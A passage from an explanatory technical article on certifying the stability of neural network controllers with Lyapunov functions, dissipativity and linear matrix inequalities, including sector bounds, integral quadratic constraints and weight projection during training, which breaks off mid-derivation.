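# Stability Constraints for Learned Neural Controllers: Lyapunov Functions, Dissipativity and Linear Matrix Inequalities

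## What a stability certificate for a neural controller says

A feedback controller measures a physical system and acts on it according to the measurement. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. The controller of a self-balancing scooter reads the tilt of the platform many times a second and sets the torque of the wheels. The physical system is called the plant, and the plant and controller together are called the closed loop. Roughly, a closed loop is stable if it settles back at its operating point after a push.

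Traditionally, engineers wrote a controller as a formula and proved on paper that it was stable. *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out that researchers now increasingly train neural networks as controllers, even though the stability of the resulting closed loop is difficult to certify. The network takes in measurements and outputs a command, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights until the behaviour scores well. A stability certificate is a proof that the closed loop returns to its operating point from every starting condition in a stated set. The proof usually rests on a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the system's state. In many cases a computer can find this function by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard kind of matrix problem. If the network's weights appear in the inequality, an engineer can also use it during training and accept only weights that come with a proof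 of stability.

### What reward leaves out

Many neural controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. A formula assigns a reward or a cost to every step, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve the total. The total usually discounts the future, so a cost one step ahead counts for only a fraction of the same cost now. That fraction is called the discount factor.

A controller that minimizes the total discounted cost can still fail to stabilize the plant. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, give an example that goes back to Postoyan and colleagues. A plant with state x and command u moves to state 2x + u at each step, and the cost of the step is x² + u². The optimal command is a fixed multiple of x, and it stabilizes the loop if and only if the discount factor exceeds 1/3.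 For a factor of 0.2, their formula gives u = −0.618x, and the state grows by 38% a step. The cost per step grows by 91%, but the discount divides it by five each time, so the sum converges to about 2.24 times the square of the starting state. Every proportional feedback that stabilizes this plant has a total cost of more than 2.5 times that square. Training that found the optimal controller would therefore return one under which the state goes to infinity.

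Practitioners choose discount factors much closer to 1, but the threshold depends on the plant. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general version. Its stability argument holds when J + ε is smaller than Q divided by (1 − discount factor), where J is the optimal total cost from a given state, Q is the cost of that state in the current step, and ε is the policy's optimality gap. If J is large even with the best controller, the discount factor has to be very close to 1, and imperfect training reduces the remaining margin.

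Averaging can also hide instability. Engineers often train one controller over a range of plants, with different masses or friction, for example. The controller with the best average reward may be unstable on some of them. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) shows this with a controller that oscillates and drifts after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Those plants may be a small fraction of the range, so empirical tests can easily miss them.

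In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) maximize reward but impose a mathematical property of the closed loop as a hard constraint, so higher reward cannot make up for violating it. They keep the reward because it can express goals that a stability condition cannot. Even for a linear plant, a reward that is not quadratic may have a nonlinear optimal controller, which is one reason to use a neural network.

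### Lyapunov's argument on a one-neuron loop

A loop with one state and one neuron is enough to see how the proof works. Take the plant x' = x + u, where x' is the rate of change of x. Without control (u = 0) the state grows exponentially, and a deviation of 0.1 becomes a deviation of 2 in about three units of time. The controller is u = −2 tanh(x). The function tanh, a common activation function in neural networks, is close to x for small x and levels off at 1 and −1. The closed loop is

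x' = x − 2 tanh(x).

An equilibrium is a state at which x' = 0. This loop has equilibria at zero and at the two other points where x = 2 tanh(x), about 1.915 and −1.915. Between those two points, the control outweighs the plant's own growth and x returns to zero. Beyond them, the control is too weak to do this because tanh has almost levelled off and the command cannot exceed 2 in size, so x moves away from zero and never returns. For example, x slowly returns to zero from 1.9 but not from 2. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to it. For the equilibrium at zero, this is |x| < 1.915.

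For one state variable a sketch of the graph settles all this. For ten variables and a few hundred neurons there is no graph to sketch and no formula for the trajectories. Lyapunov's method needs neither. In the version that Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, teaches, one looks for a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and computes its rate of change along the motion, V' = (gradient of V) · x'. This takes only the equation of the loop. For the tanh loop, V = x²/2 gives

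V' = x · x' = x² − 2x tanh(x),

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1.915, zero at the three equilibria, and positive further out.

Even if V' < 0 has been proved at every point of a region D except the equilibrium, a trajectory that starts in D can leave it and fail to converge. For example, the two-dimensional loop x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂ spirals slowly inwards, and V = x₁² + x₂² satisfies V' = −0.2V. Let D be the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A trajectory from (0.9, 0.9) starts with V = 1.62 and crosses the edge x₁ = 1 after about 0.14 units of time, when V has fallen to about 1.58. If a motor reaches its limit just beyond that edge, so that different equations hold there, the state may never come back, and the proof on D does not rule this out.

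The remedy is to start from a sublevel set, the set of states where V is at most some number ρ, with ρ small enough that the set is bounded and lies wholly inside D. A trajectory could leave this set only if V rose above ρ, but V falls everywhere in the set. The set is therefore invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside never leaves. V also cannot level off at some value L above zero. On the closed band of states where V lies between L and its starting value, V' has a largest value, and that value is negative, say −m. V would then drop by at least m in every unit of time and sink below L. Hence V tends to zero and the state tends to the equilibrium, so the whole sublevel set belongs to the region of attraction. In the square, the argument covers the disc of radius less than 1 but not the corners.

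Digital controllers act in steps, so the state can cross a boundary without landing on it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore surrounds the verified region X with a larger set that contains every state reachable from X in one step. The limit c* is the lowest value of V in the part of this larger set outside X. If a state in X has V below c*, the next state has an even lower V, so it must also be in X.

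Plots of where V decreases need the same care. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) plots this region for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, and finds that V also decreases at some states outside the sublevel set with the formal guarantee. The paper takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That may well be right, but one of these additional states gains a guarantee only if it belongs to a sublevel set that lies entirely within the region where V decreases.

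For the tanh loop, the sublevel sets of x²/2 are intervals around zero, any ρ below about 1.83 works, and the argument recovers the entire true region. Tedrake gets an equally tight answer for x' = −x + x³. In higher dimensions, the sublevel sets of a convenient V seldom have the shape of the true region, so researchers settle for what *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) calls an inner estimate, a certified region that lies inside the region of attraction and is often much smaller. The conclusion is global only if V decreases everywhere and grows without limit as the state does. No global certificate exists for the tanh loop, or for any controller of this plant with a bounded output, because a large enough x always exceeds the command in magnitude.

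Lyapunov's condition also explains why a discounted optimum may not be stable. Tedrake notes that without a discount, the optimal remaining cost falls along the trajectory at exactly the rate at which the loop incurs cost, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function. With a discount, the two rates are no longer equal. In the doubling example, the optimal cost is 2.24x², which rises at every step because x does. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that a discounted optimum implies even local stability only under further conditions.

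### Disturbances and dissipativity

So far the loop runs undisturbed. A real plant meets wind, load changes and sensor noise, and an engineer wants to know how strongly it reacts. Let d be the disturbance and e the output that ought to stay small, such as a tracking error. Willems (2006), who had introduced dissipative systems in 1972, describes them as the generalization of Lyapunov functions to open systems, that is, systems with inputs from outside. Two functions define the property. The storage function S(x) is never negative and measures something like the energy in the system. The supply rate s(d, e) measures how fast energy can come in. The system is dissipative if

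S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫ s(d(t), e(t)) dt, with the integral running from 0 to T,

for every T ≥ 0. Stored energy may grow by no more than the total supply. Van der Schaft (2017), in *L2-Gain and Passivity Techniques in Nonlinear Control*, requires this for every initial state and every allowed input, so the inequality is a claim about all disturbances at once, including ones that no simulation ever tried.

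The choice of supply rate determines what the claim amounts to. Junnarkar and colleagues list three common ones:

- s = 0 corresponds to stability. Storage can never grow, so if S is positive away from the equilibrium, its bounded sublevel sets are invariant and a state that starts near the equilibrium stays near it. For convergence the storage has to fall strictly, as in Lyapunov's argument.
- s = γ²|d|² − |e|² gives an L2 gain of at most γ. Since S(x(T)) cannot be negative, rearranging shows that the integral of |e|² is at most γ² times the integral of |d|², plus S(x(0)). The output energy is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, apart from the effect of the starting state.
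- s = d · e gives passivity. If d is a force and e the velocity at the point where it acts, their product is power, and a passive system can never return more energy than it received and had in store. This is useful for systems built from several parts, because the storage functions of passive parts in a feedback connection add up to one for the whole.

The tanh loop close to zero behaves like x' = −x. Add a disturbance, x' = −x + d, and observe e = x. With S = x²,

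S' = −2x² + 2xd = d² − x² − (x − d)² ≤ d² − e²,

and integrating gives an L2 gain of at most 1. With S = x²/2 instead, S' = −x² + xd ≤ d · e, so the system is also passive. Neither result carries over to the full tanh loop without a restriction. One shove of finite energy that carries x past 1.915 produces an output of infinite energy, so no finite γ holds for all disturbances, and a gain bound for that loop has to come with a limit on the disturbance.

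### Linear matrix inequalities

The hard part is finding V or S. For a linear loop x' = Ax, where x is now a vector and A a matrix, there is a complete recipe. Try V = xᵀPx with P a symmetric matrix. Then V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, and V is a Lyapunov function if

P > 0 and AᵀP + PA < 0,

where for a matrix "> 0" stands for positive definite (xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x) and "< 0" for negative definite. Lyapunov showed in about 1890, according to the history in Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, that every trajectory of the linear loop converges to zero if and only if such a P exists. One can even pick any positive definite Q and solve the linear equations AᵀP + PA = −Q.

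A mass on a spring with friction, with position q and velocity v, follows q' = v and v' = −q − v, so the matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Energy, V = q² + v², is the natural first guess and corresponds to P = I, the identity matrix. It fails the strict inequality even though the loop is stable, because V' = −2v² is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest. LaSalle's theorem, a refinement of Lyapunov's, covers such cases. If P instead has rows (p, r) and (r, s), where p, r and s are numbers, then AᵀP + PA has rows (−2r, p − r − s) and (p − r − s, 2r − 2s). Setting this equal to −I gives r = 1/2, then s = 1, then p = 3/2. The determinant of P is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, so P is positive definite, and V = 1.5q² + qv + v² satisfies V' = −q² − v², which is negative everywhere except at q = v = 0.

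The entries of AᵀP + PA are linear in the unknowns p, r and s, so the condition on this matrix is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). An LMI requires a symmetric matrix F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ, with fixed matrices F and unknown numbers z, to be positive or negative definite, or semidefinite in the non-strict version. Its solutions z form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. For the mass and spring, minimizing p + s subject to AᵀP + PA ≤ −I is an SDP, and its solution is the matrix just found, with p + s = 2.5. Boyd and colleagues explain that computers solve such problems reliably in polynomial time, and that the interior-point methods Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed for them in 1988 are also very fast in practice.

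In the 1940s Lur'e and others in the Soviet Union studied the stability of linear control systems with a single nonlinear element in the actuator, a form that includes x' = x − 2 tanh(x). The graphical tests of the 1960s solved the problem for one nonlinearity but did not extend usefully to several. In 1982 Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii reduced the version with many nonlinearities to a convex problem with LMIs and solved it by computer. A network with 200 tanh neurons in a loop with a linear plant is, mathematically, Lur'e's problem with 200 nonlinearities.

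For a linear loop with a known A, the test is exact. Otherwise it is usually only sufficient, so a failed search does not prove the loop unstable. If A can be any mixture of several known matrices, a single P that satisfies the inequality for each matrix certifies every mixture, but Tedrake warns that a family can be stable without a common P. For the doubling plant, for example, Long and colleagues apply LMIs that use only the plant and the cost, and these certify the optimal policy only for discount factors above 0.809, though the true threshold is 1/3. When they let V rise at single steps, provided that a weighted average over two steps falls, the bound drops to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

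To extend the mass-and-spring example to a trained network, engineers first write the stability condition for a loop with many tanh units. They replace each unit with a bound on its graph (a sector bound) and must handle products of P and the unknown weights, which make the condition nonlinear. Training then has to keep the weights within the set that the condition allows. Once the network is trained, engineers can measure the certified region and compare it with the true one, determine which disturbances and deliberate attacks the proof covers, and check whether the physical plant satisfies the assumptions used to build the matrices.

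## Writing the stability condition as a matrix inequality on the weights

Lyapunov's inequality for the mass and spring starts from a matrix A. A loop containing a neural network has no such matrix, but most of it is still linear. The network alternates between multiplying by weights, which is linear, and applying activation functions, which act on one number at a time. The standard method obtains another LMI by keeping the linear part unchanged and replacing each activation function with a quadratic inequality that its input and output always satisfy.

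### Separating the linear part from the rest

For the one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x), write v for the input of the neuron and w for its output:

x' = x − 2w, v = x, w = tanh(v).

The first two equations are linear, and the third contains everything that is not.

A plant can have nonlinear parts too. Junnarkar and colleagues balance a simulated pendulum whose angle θ from the upright position follows

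θ'' = −(μ/mℓ²) θ' + (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²),

where m is the mass, ℓ the length, μ the friction coefficient, g the acceleration of gravity and u the torque of the controller. If the sine gets its own equation, as the tanh did, the rest is linear. Their design model, the description of the plant for which they prove the certificate, always has this form: a linear system connected to a block Δ. They call the block an uncertainty even when it is a known function such as the sine, because the proof uses only a bound on it in either case. In their second experiment the uncertainty is real. A cart carries a flexible metal rod, the design model treats the rod as rigid, and Δ stands for any modelling error with a gain of at most 0.1. They chose that figure so that the flexible rod falls within the family.

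The network goes into the same form. Take two hidden layers, with measurement y, command u and activation function φ:

h₁ = φ(W₁y + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), u = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Stack the outputs of all neurons into one vector w = (h₁, h₂) and their inputs into v. Leaving out the biases b, which one can treat as weights on a constant input of 1, the network becomes

v = Kw + Ly, u = Nw, w = φ(v),

where K has block rows (0, 0) and (W₂, 0), L has block rows W₁ and 0, and N = (0, W₃). With 32 neurons in each layer, K is a 64 × 64 matrix with W₂ in its lower left corner. This is called the implicit form, because w = φ(Kw + Ly) has w on both sides. For a layered network the equation is easy to solve: the zeros in K mean that h₁ depends only on y, and h₂ only on h₁.

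Nothing in the form requires those zeros. Junnarkar and colleagues allow K to be any matrix for which the equation has exactly one solution, and they give the controller a memory, a state ξ of its own:

ξ' = K₁ξ + K₂w + K₃y
v = K₄ξ + K₅w + K₆y
u = K₇ξ + K₈w + K₉y
w = φ(v).

They call this a recurrent implicit neural network (RINN), and its weights are the nine matrices K₁ to K₉. Setting K₅ = 0 gives an ordinary kind of recurrent network, and removing ξ and K₉ leaves a form that includes the layered network above. The memory matters when the controller cannot measure the whole state. Their pendulum controller, for example, receives the angle but not the angular velocity.

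A full K₅ can make the command ambiguous, because the equation for the neuron outputs may have more than one solution. For example, the single-neuron equation w = tanh(2w + y) has three solutions at y = 0 (0 and about ±0.958). Junnarkar and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring ΛK₅ + K₅ᵀΛ − 2Λ < 0 for some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries. For one neuron, this condition reduces to K₅ < 1.

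Now connect the two systems. Let x contain the states of the plant and the controller, and let v and w contain the inputs and outputs of all the nonlinear parts, the plant's as well as the network's. Eliminating u and y leaves

x' = Ax + Bw + Ed
v = Cx + Dw + Fd
e = Gx + Hw + Jd
w = Δ(v),

with d the disturbance and e the output that ought to stay small. The controller's weights enter the matrices A to J in an affine way, as constants plus linear terms. For the one-neuron loop, A = 1, B = −2 and C = 1, and D is zero.

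### Sector bounds and quadratic constraints

For positive v, tanh(v) lies between 0 and v, and for negative v it lies between v and 0. The numbers w and v − w therefore never have opposite signs, so

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

The ReLU function returns v when v is positive and 0 otherwise, so one of the factors w and v − w is always zero and the inequality holds with equality. The graphs of both functions lie between the lines through the origin with slopes 0 and 1, so control engineers say that the functions lie in the sector [0, 1]. For a general sector [α, β], the condition is (w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

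Every neuron has its own inequality. Multiply the one for neuron i by a number 2λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them all up:

2λ₁w₁(v₁ − w₁) + 2λ₂w₂(v₂ − w₂) + … ≥ 0.

In matrix notation the left side is [v; w]ᵀM[v; w], where [v; w] is v stacked on w. The matrix M has block rows (0, Λ) and (Λ, −2Λ), where Λ is a diagonal matrix with the multipliers λᵢ on its diagonal. Λ is diagonal because a sector bound relates each neuron's output only to its own input. Off-diagonal entries would add products such as w₁v₂, and the sector bound does not fix their sign. The solver chooses the multipliers together with P.

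In *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2022) write an activation function with φ(0) = 0 as a gain times v, where the gain φ(v)/v depends on v. For tanh, this gain is close to 1 near zero and falls towards 0 for large inputs. A sector bound gives only the range of the gain, not how it depends on v, so a proof that uses the bound must hold for every gain between 0 and 1, even if the gains differ between neurons and change over time. Such a proof covers far more controllers than the trained one, so a stable loop can fail the test.

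The inequality for tanh holds at every instant. For the dissipativity proof it is enough if

∫ [v; w]ᵀM[v; w] dt ≥ 0, with the integral running from 0 to T,

for every T ≥ 0. This is a static integral quadratic constraint (IQC). The modelling error in the flexible rod needs the weaker form. A vibrating part can have a sizeable output at a moment when its input is zero, so no bound holds instant by instant. A gain of 0.1 still limits the accumulated energy, since the integral of |w|² is at most 0.01 times that of |v|².

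In a dynamic IQC, v and w pass through a linear filter and the integral applies to the filter's output, so the constraint can relate present values to earlier ones. Junnarkar and colleagues handle a class of these by adding the filter's states to x. The transformed block then satisfies a static constraint. They use only "hard" constraints, which hold for every finite T. A "soft" constraint holds only over infinite time and needs a more careful argument, because the integral may be negative at some finite T.

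### The dissipativity inequality

Take a storage function S(x) = xᵀPx with P ≥ 0, and a quadratic supply rate s(d, e) = [d; e]ᵀX[d; e]. Lemma 2 of Junnarkar and colleagues asks for a P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that

2xᵀP(Ax + Bw + Ed) + λ[v; w]ᵀM[v; w] − s(d, e) ≤ 0

for all vectors x, w and d, where v and e stand for the linear expressions given above. All three terms are quadratic in the stacked vector z = (x, w, d), so the left side equals zᵀQz for a symmetric matrix Q, and the requirement is simply Q ≤ 0. Multiplying out gives

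Q = Q₁ + λTᵀMT − UᵀXU,

where

- Q₁ has block rows (AᵀP + PA, PB, PE), (BᵀP, 0, 0) and (EᵀP, 0, 0);
- T, with block rows (C, D, F) and (0, I, 0), turns z into [v; w];
- U, with block rows (0, 0, I) and (G, H, J), turns z into [d; e].

To see that this proves dissipativity, insert the values of x, w and d along an actual trajectory. The first term is then the rate of change of S. Integrating from 0 to T gives

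S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) + λ ∫ [v; w]ᵀM[v; w] dt ≤ ∫ s(d, e) dt.

The integral with M is nonnegative because v and w come from the real nonlinear block and satisfy its constraint. Dropping it leaves the inequality that defines dissipativity. The argument uses the constraint only under an integral, so an IQC is enough.

The term with λ makes the search possible. In the stability case, where d = 0 and s = 0, setting λ to zero would require the inequality to hold for every pair of x and w, whether or not the pair satisfies the constraint. Since the first term is linear in w, this would force PB = 0. With λ > 0, the first term may be positive for pairs that violate the constraint, because the second term can be negative enough to compensate. Control theorists call this technique the S-procedure. For several nonlinear parts, M combines their blocks, each with its own multipliers, which can absorb λ.

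When the loop's matrices are known, Q is affine in P and the multipliers, so Q ≤ 0 is an LMI. If the weights are also unknown, PA and PB are products of unknowns, so training methods first need a change of variables to make the condition convex.

### The one-neuron loop, globally and locally

Try V = px² for x' = x − 2w with the sector [0, 1], which tanh satisfies for every input. The matrix Q has rows

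(2p, λ − 2p) and (λ − 2p, −2λ).

A negative semidefinite matrix cannot have a positive diagonal entry, so p > 0 is impossible and no certificate exists. This is because w = 0 satisfies the sector inequality for every x. The sector therefore includes a controller that does nothing, and the state grows exponentially under it.

The problem here is that the whole command passes through the tanh. In a RINN, the matrix K₉ sends the measurement directly to the command. Suppose the controller is u = −2x + c tanh(x), so that x' = −x + c tanh(x). Now Q has rows (−2p, λ + cp) and (λ + cp, −2λ), and a suitable λ exists whenever c < 1. The linear term stabilizes the plant even if the neuron's output is zero. This is how Junnarkar and colleagues can use the sector [0, 1] for all their neurons without limiting the neurons' inputs. Setting all the neuron outputs to zero in the inequality shows that the linear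 part of any certified RINN meets the same stability or gain requirement on its own, with the same P, so the neurons can improve the reward but cannot stabilize a loop that the linear part leaves unstable.

To certify u = −2 tanh(x) itself, one has to restrict x. On |x| ≤ 1.5 the gain tanh(x)/x is smallest at the two ends, where it is 0.905/1.5, or about 0.603. There tanh lies in the sector [α, 1] with α = 0.603, and a controller that does nothing no longer qualifies. With V = x² and the constraint 2λ(w − αx)(x − w) ≥ 0, the rows of Q are

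(2 − 2λα, λ(1 + α) − 2) and (λ(1 + α) − 2, −2λ).

This matrix is negative definite exactly when λ > 0 and its determinant is positive, which works out as

(1 − α)²λ² − 4αλ + 4 < 0.

For α = 0.603, any multiplier λ between about 1.9 and 13.5 works. At the midpoint, λ = 7.7, the rows of Q are about (−7.29, 10.35) and (10.35, −15.40).

The quadratic expression in λ takes negative values only if α > 1/2, because when the controller is written as a gain k times x, the loop becomes x' = (1 − 2k)x, which decays only for k > 1/2. On an interval |x| ≤ r the smallest gain is tanh(r)/r, which exceeds 1/2 for every r below 1.915. The LMI therefore certifies every closed interval inside the region of attraction, and together these intervals make up the whole region.

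Such a perfect result depends on having only one state and one neuron. The lower line of the sector touches the graph of tanh at the edge of the interval, so the controller actually reaches the worst gain in the sector. This already fails with a second neuron. The command −3 tanh(x) + tanh(x) equals −2 tanh(x), so the controller is unchanged, but an engineer who enters it as two neurons with separate sector bounds must allow for a gain of α in the first and 1 in the second. The loop could then be x' = (2 − 3α)x, which decays only for α > 2/3, so the certified interval shrinks to |x| < 1.29 at best.

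A real network has dozens of neurons that respond to the same few state variables, but the sector bounds treat their gains as independent, which makes the stability condition conservative. Additional states make it more conservative, because the sublevel sets of xᵀPx are ellipsoids that must fit inside the set where the sector bounds hold.

### Keeping the state where the bound holds

A local sector bound holds only while the neuron's input, or the plant variable it applies to, stays within its range. For a pendulum, Junnarkar and colleagues use the fact that the sine lies in the sector [0, 1] for angles between −π and π. Just beyond π, the sine and the angle have opposite signs, and the inequality is false. The integral with M may then be negative, so one can no longer drop it from the proof.

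Lemma 2 has no condition that keeps the angle within π, so the designer adds one by choosing a sublevel set xᵀPx ≤ ρ that lies inside the valid range. If θ = cᵀx, the largest angle in that set is √(ρcᵀP⁻¹c), so ρ can be at most π²/(cᵀP⁻¹c). Because x includes the controller's memory, the guarantee also depends on that memory's initial value.

In training, Junnarkar and colleagues start the pendulum at angles of up to 0.6π and end a run if the angle passes π. This keeps the training data in the range where the sector holds, but it takes a separate calculation to check whether all those starting states lie in a suitable sublevel set. Another option is to use a sector that is valid for all angles, roughly [−0.217, 1] for the sine, but this makes the LMI harder to satisfy.

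The trajectory starts inside the set, where the sector bound holds and V is falling, and it could leave only if V first rose above ρ, so it stays inside. The argument is therefore not circular, even though it uses the sector bound to prove that the state stays in the set, and the bound holds only because the state stays there.

### Analysing a finished network

This form of the method comes from *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020). Researchers had already used quadratic constraints to bound network outputs and to study stability. Yin and colleagues combined local sector bounds with a Lyapunov function to compute an ellipsoid inside the region of attraction. Their plant is discrete-time, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), so AᵀPA − P replaces AᵀP + PA. The network is an ordinary layered one with fixed weights.

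The engineer assumes a range for the inputs of the first layer, say from −δ to δ. This gives a range for the outputs of that layer, hence for the inputs of the second layer, and so on. Each range determines a local sector.

The ranges can widen quickly from layer to layer. If the first-layer inputs lie within ±0.1, the outputs lie within about ±0.0997. A second-layer neuron with 32 incoming weights of size 0.5 then has an input range of ±1.59, and its lower slope drops to about 0.58. The input reaches the ends of that range only if all 32 outputs reach their extremes at once, which may never happen with a plant that has two state variables.

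A second LMI keeps the state in the region where these sectors hold. For each neuron in the first layer, with W its row of weights and an equilibrium at zero, the matrix with block rows (δ², W) and (Wᵀ, P) must be positive semidefinite. This is equivalent to WP⁻¹Wᵀ ≤ δ², which means the neuron's input stays within ±δ everywhere in the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. For the one-neuron loop, W = 1 and δ = 1.5, so P must be at least 1/2.25, and the largest ellipsoid allowed is the interval |x| ≤ 1.5. An SDP then minimizes the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which tends to make the ellipsoid large.

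A smaller δ gives tighter sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a smaller set. Yin and colleagues suggest solving the problem for a grid of δ values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. They also handle nonzero equilibria by defining each sector relative to the point on the activation function's graph that corresponds to the neuron's input at equilibrium.

Their first example is a pendulum with a torque limit of 0.7 newton metres, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons trained by reinforcement learning. The linear theorem does not cover this plant, so they use a second theorem that adds IQCs for the plant's nonlinear and uncertain parts. They keep the angle within 0.73 radians, where θ − sin θ lies in the sector [0, 0.087]. This determines the gain sin θ/θ to within 9%, whereas over ±π the gain can be anywhere from 0 to 1. They represent the torque limit by another local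 sector, whose lower slope is the limit divided by the largest torque the network can request in the assumed range. Solving the SDP with δ = 0.1 gives an ellipsoid that satisfies all these assumptions.

The second example, a car keeping its lane at 28 metres per second, shows how much a better description of the neurons can help. A sector bound allows a neuron's gain to jump from one end of the sector to the other between two steps, even if the input hardly changes. The slope of tanh stays between 0 and 1, which rules this out. Yin and colleagues add an "off-by-one" IQC, which uses this slope bound to relate each neuron's input and output at one step to those at the next.

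The SDP had a solution for δ up to 0.67 with sectors alone and up to 1.4 with the additional constraint. At δ = 0.6, the constraint raised the determinant of the inverse of P, restricted to the plant's state, from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. Because an ellipsoid's volume grows with the square root of this determinant, the certified region became about 85% larger. The constraint also adds one state per neuron to the Lyapunov function, 64 for this network, and makes the computation longer. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses slopes in a related way, through an incremental constraint that compares the outputs for any two inputs from given sets. Its conditions are also somewhat conservative so that they can be written as LMIs.

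An IQC is awkward to use when the engineer knows only that a mass or a spring constant lies between two values. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) extends the analysis to plants in which each entry of A and B has a lower and an upper limit. The inequality of Yin and colleagues contains AᵀPA, which is quadratic in A. Zhang and Xu use a standard step, the Schur complement, to rewrite it as a larger matrix inequality in which A and B appear only linearly. As with mixtures of known matrices in a linear loop, it is then enough for a single P and a single set of multipliers to satisfy the inequality at every corner of the box of possible matrices. V then falls at each step for any matrices in the box, even if the parameters drift within it during operation.

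The number of corners can reach 2 to the power n(n + m) for n states and m commands. Zhang and Xu therefore derive three relaxed conditions that do not use the corners, and prove that if one has a solution, so do the others. They compare the running times and the regions on a chain of carts joined by springs, with stiffness 1 ± 0.05 and damping coefficient 0.1 ± 0.005.

| Carts | Time, all corners | Time, fastest relaxed condition | Region volume, all corners | Region volume, relaxed |
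|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.15 s | 0.14 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673 s | 0.17 s | 2051 | 2036 |
| 4 | unfinished after 3 hours | 0.32 s | none | 22473 |

For three carts, the relaxed condition loses less than 1% of the volume and runs about 4,000 times faster. Zhang and Xu also reuse the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues, with a pendulum length known to within a centimetre. They linearize the pendulum first, so this certificate does not account for the sine term. The interval description treats the entries of A and B as independent, although one length determines several of them, so the proof covers combinations that no real pendulum has.

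Other analyses use coarser or finer bounds on the controller. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, split the command into a linear feedback and a network, and limit only the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change of input. They use a local sector to cover the plant's nonlinearity and its varying parameters. Any network with a Lipschitz constant below the limit then stabilizes the plant, whatever its activation functions. This condition can be strict when used to test a finished controller. For u = −2 tanh(x), no linear part works unless the slope of 2 tanh(x) exceeds 1 throughout the region, which restricts the certificate to |x| < 0.88.

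Drgoňa and colleagues treat the whole loop as a network and require the matrix of its local gains to shrink every vector. This amounts to fixing P = I, which failed for the mass and spring. With an LMI, a solver can instead search over all P.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* replaces quadratic expressions with polynomials in the state and the neuron outputs, so the certified region need not be an ellipsoid. The search alternates between two optimization problems. The second enlarges the region while keeping some of the multipliers from the first fixed.

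All these analyses can certify a finished network, but a failed search does not indicate which weights to change.

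## Projecting the weights back into the certified set during training

Training changes the weights thousands of times, and a certificate for the old weights does not cover the new ones. One remedy is parameter projection. After each update to improve the reward, if the new weights have no certificate, a second step replaces them with the nearest weights that have one, or nearly the nearest. This step is hard because it searches over the weights, the matrix P and the multipliers Λ at the same time, and these unknowns are multiplied together.

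### Products of unknowns

In the loop x' = x − c tanh(x), let the output weight c be unknown, and ask for a certificate on |x| ≤ 1. On this interval tanh lies in the sector [α, 1] with α = tanh(1), or about 0.762. With V = px² and a multiplier λ, the matrix Q has rows

(2p − 2λα, λ(1 + α) − pc) and (λ(1 + α) − pc, −2λ).

If c is known, every entry is linear in p and λ. If c is unknown, the product pc makes the condition bilinear, meaning it is linear in either p or c when the other is fixed, but not in both together. An LMI solver cannot accept a bilinear condition. For one state, replacing the unknown c with a new unknown n = pc makes the condition linear. We can then solve for p, n and λ, and recover c = n/p.

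With more states, the set of stabilizing weights may not be convex. For example, the feedback u₁ = ax₂ and u₂ = bx₁ connects the plants x₁' = −x₁ + u₁ and x₂' = −x₂ + u₂ in a loop that is stable exactly when ab < 1. The gains (a, b) = (10, 0) and (0, 10) both stabilize the loop, but their average (5, 5) does not. With those average gains, if the two states start equal and nonzero, both grow exponentially at rate 4. The solutions of an LMI always form a convex set, so no LMI in a and b alone can describe all the stabilizing gains.

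The substitution still works. For a plant x' = Aₚx + Bₚu with feedback u = Kx, Lyapunov's condition contains the product PBₚK. Multiplying the whole inequality on both sides by R = P⁻¹ turns it into

AₚR + RAₚᵀ + BₚN + NᵀBₚᵀ < 0, with N = KR,

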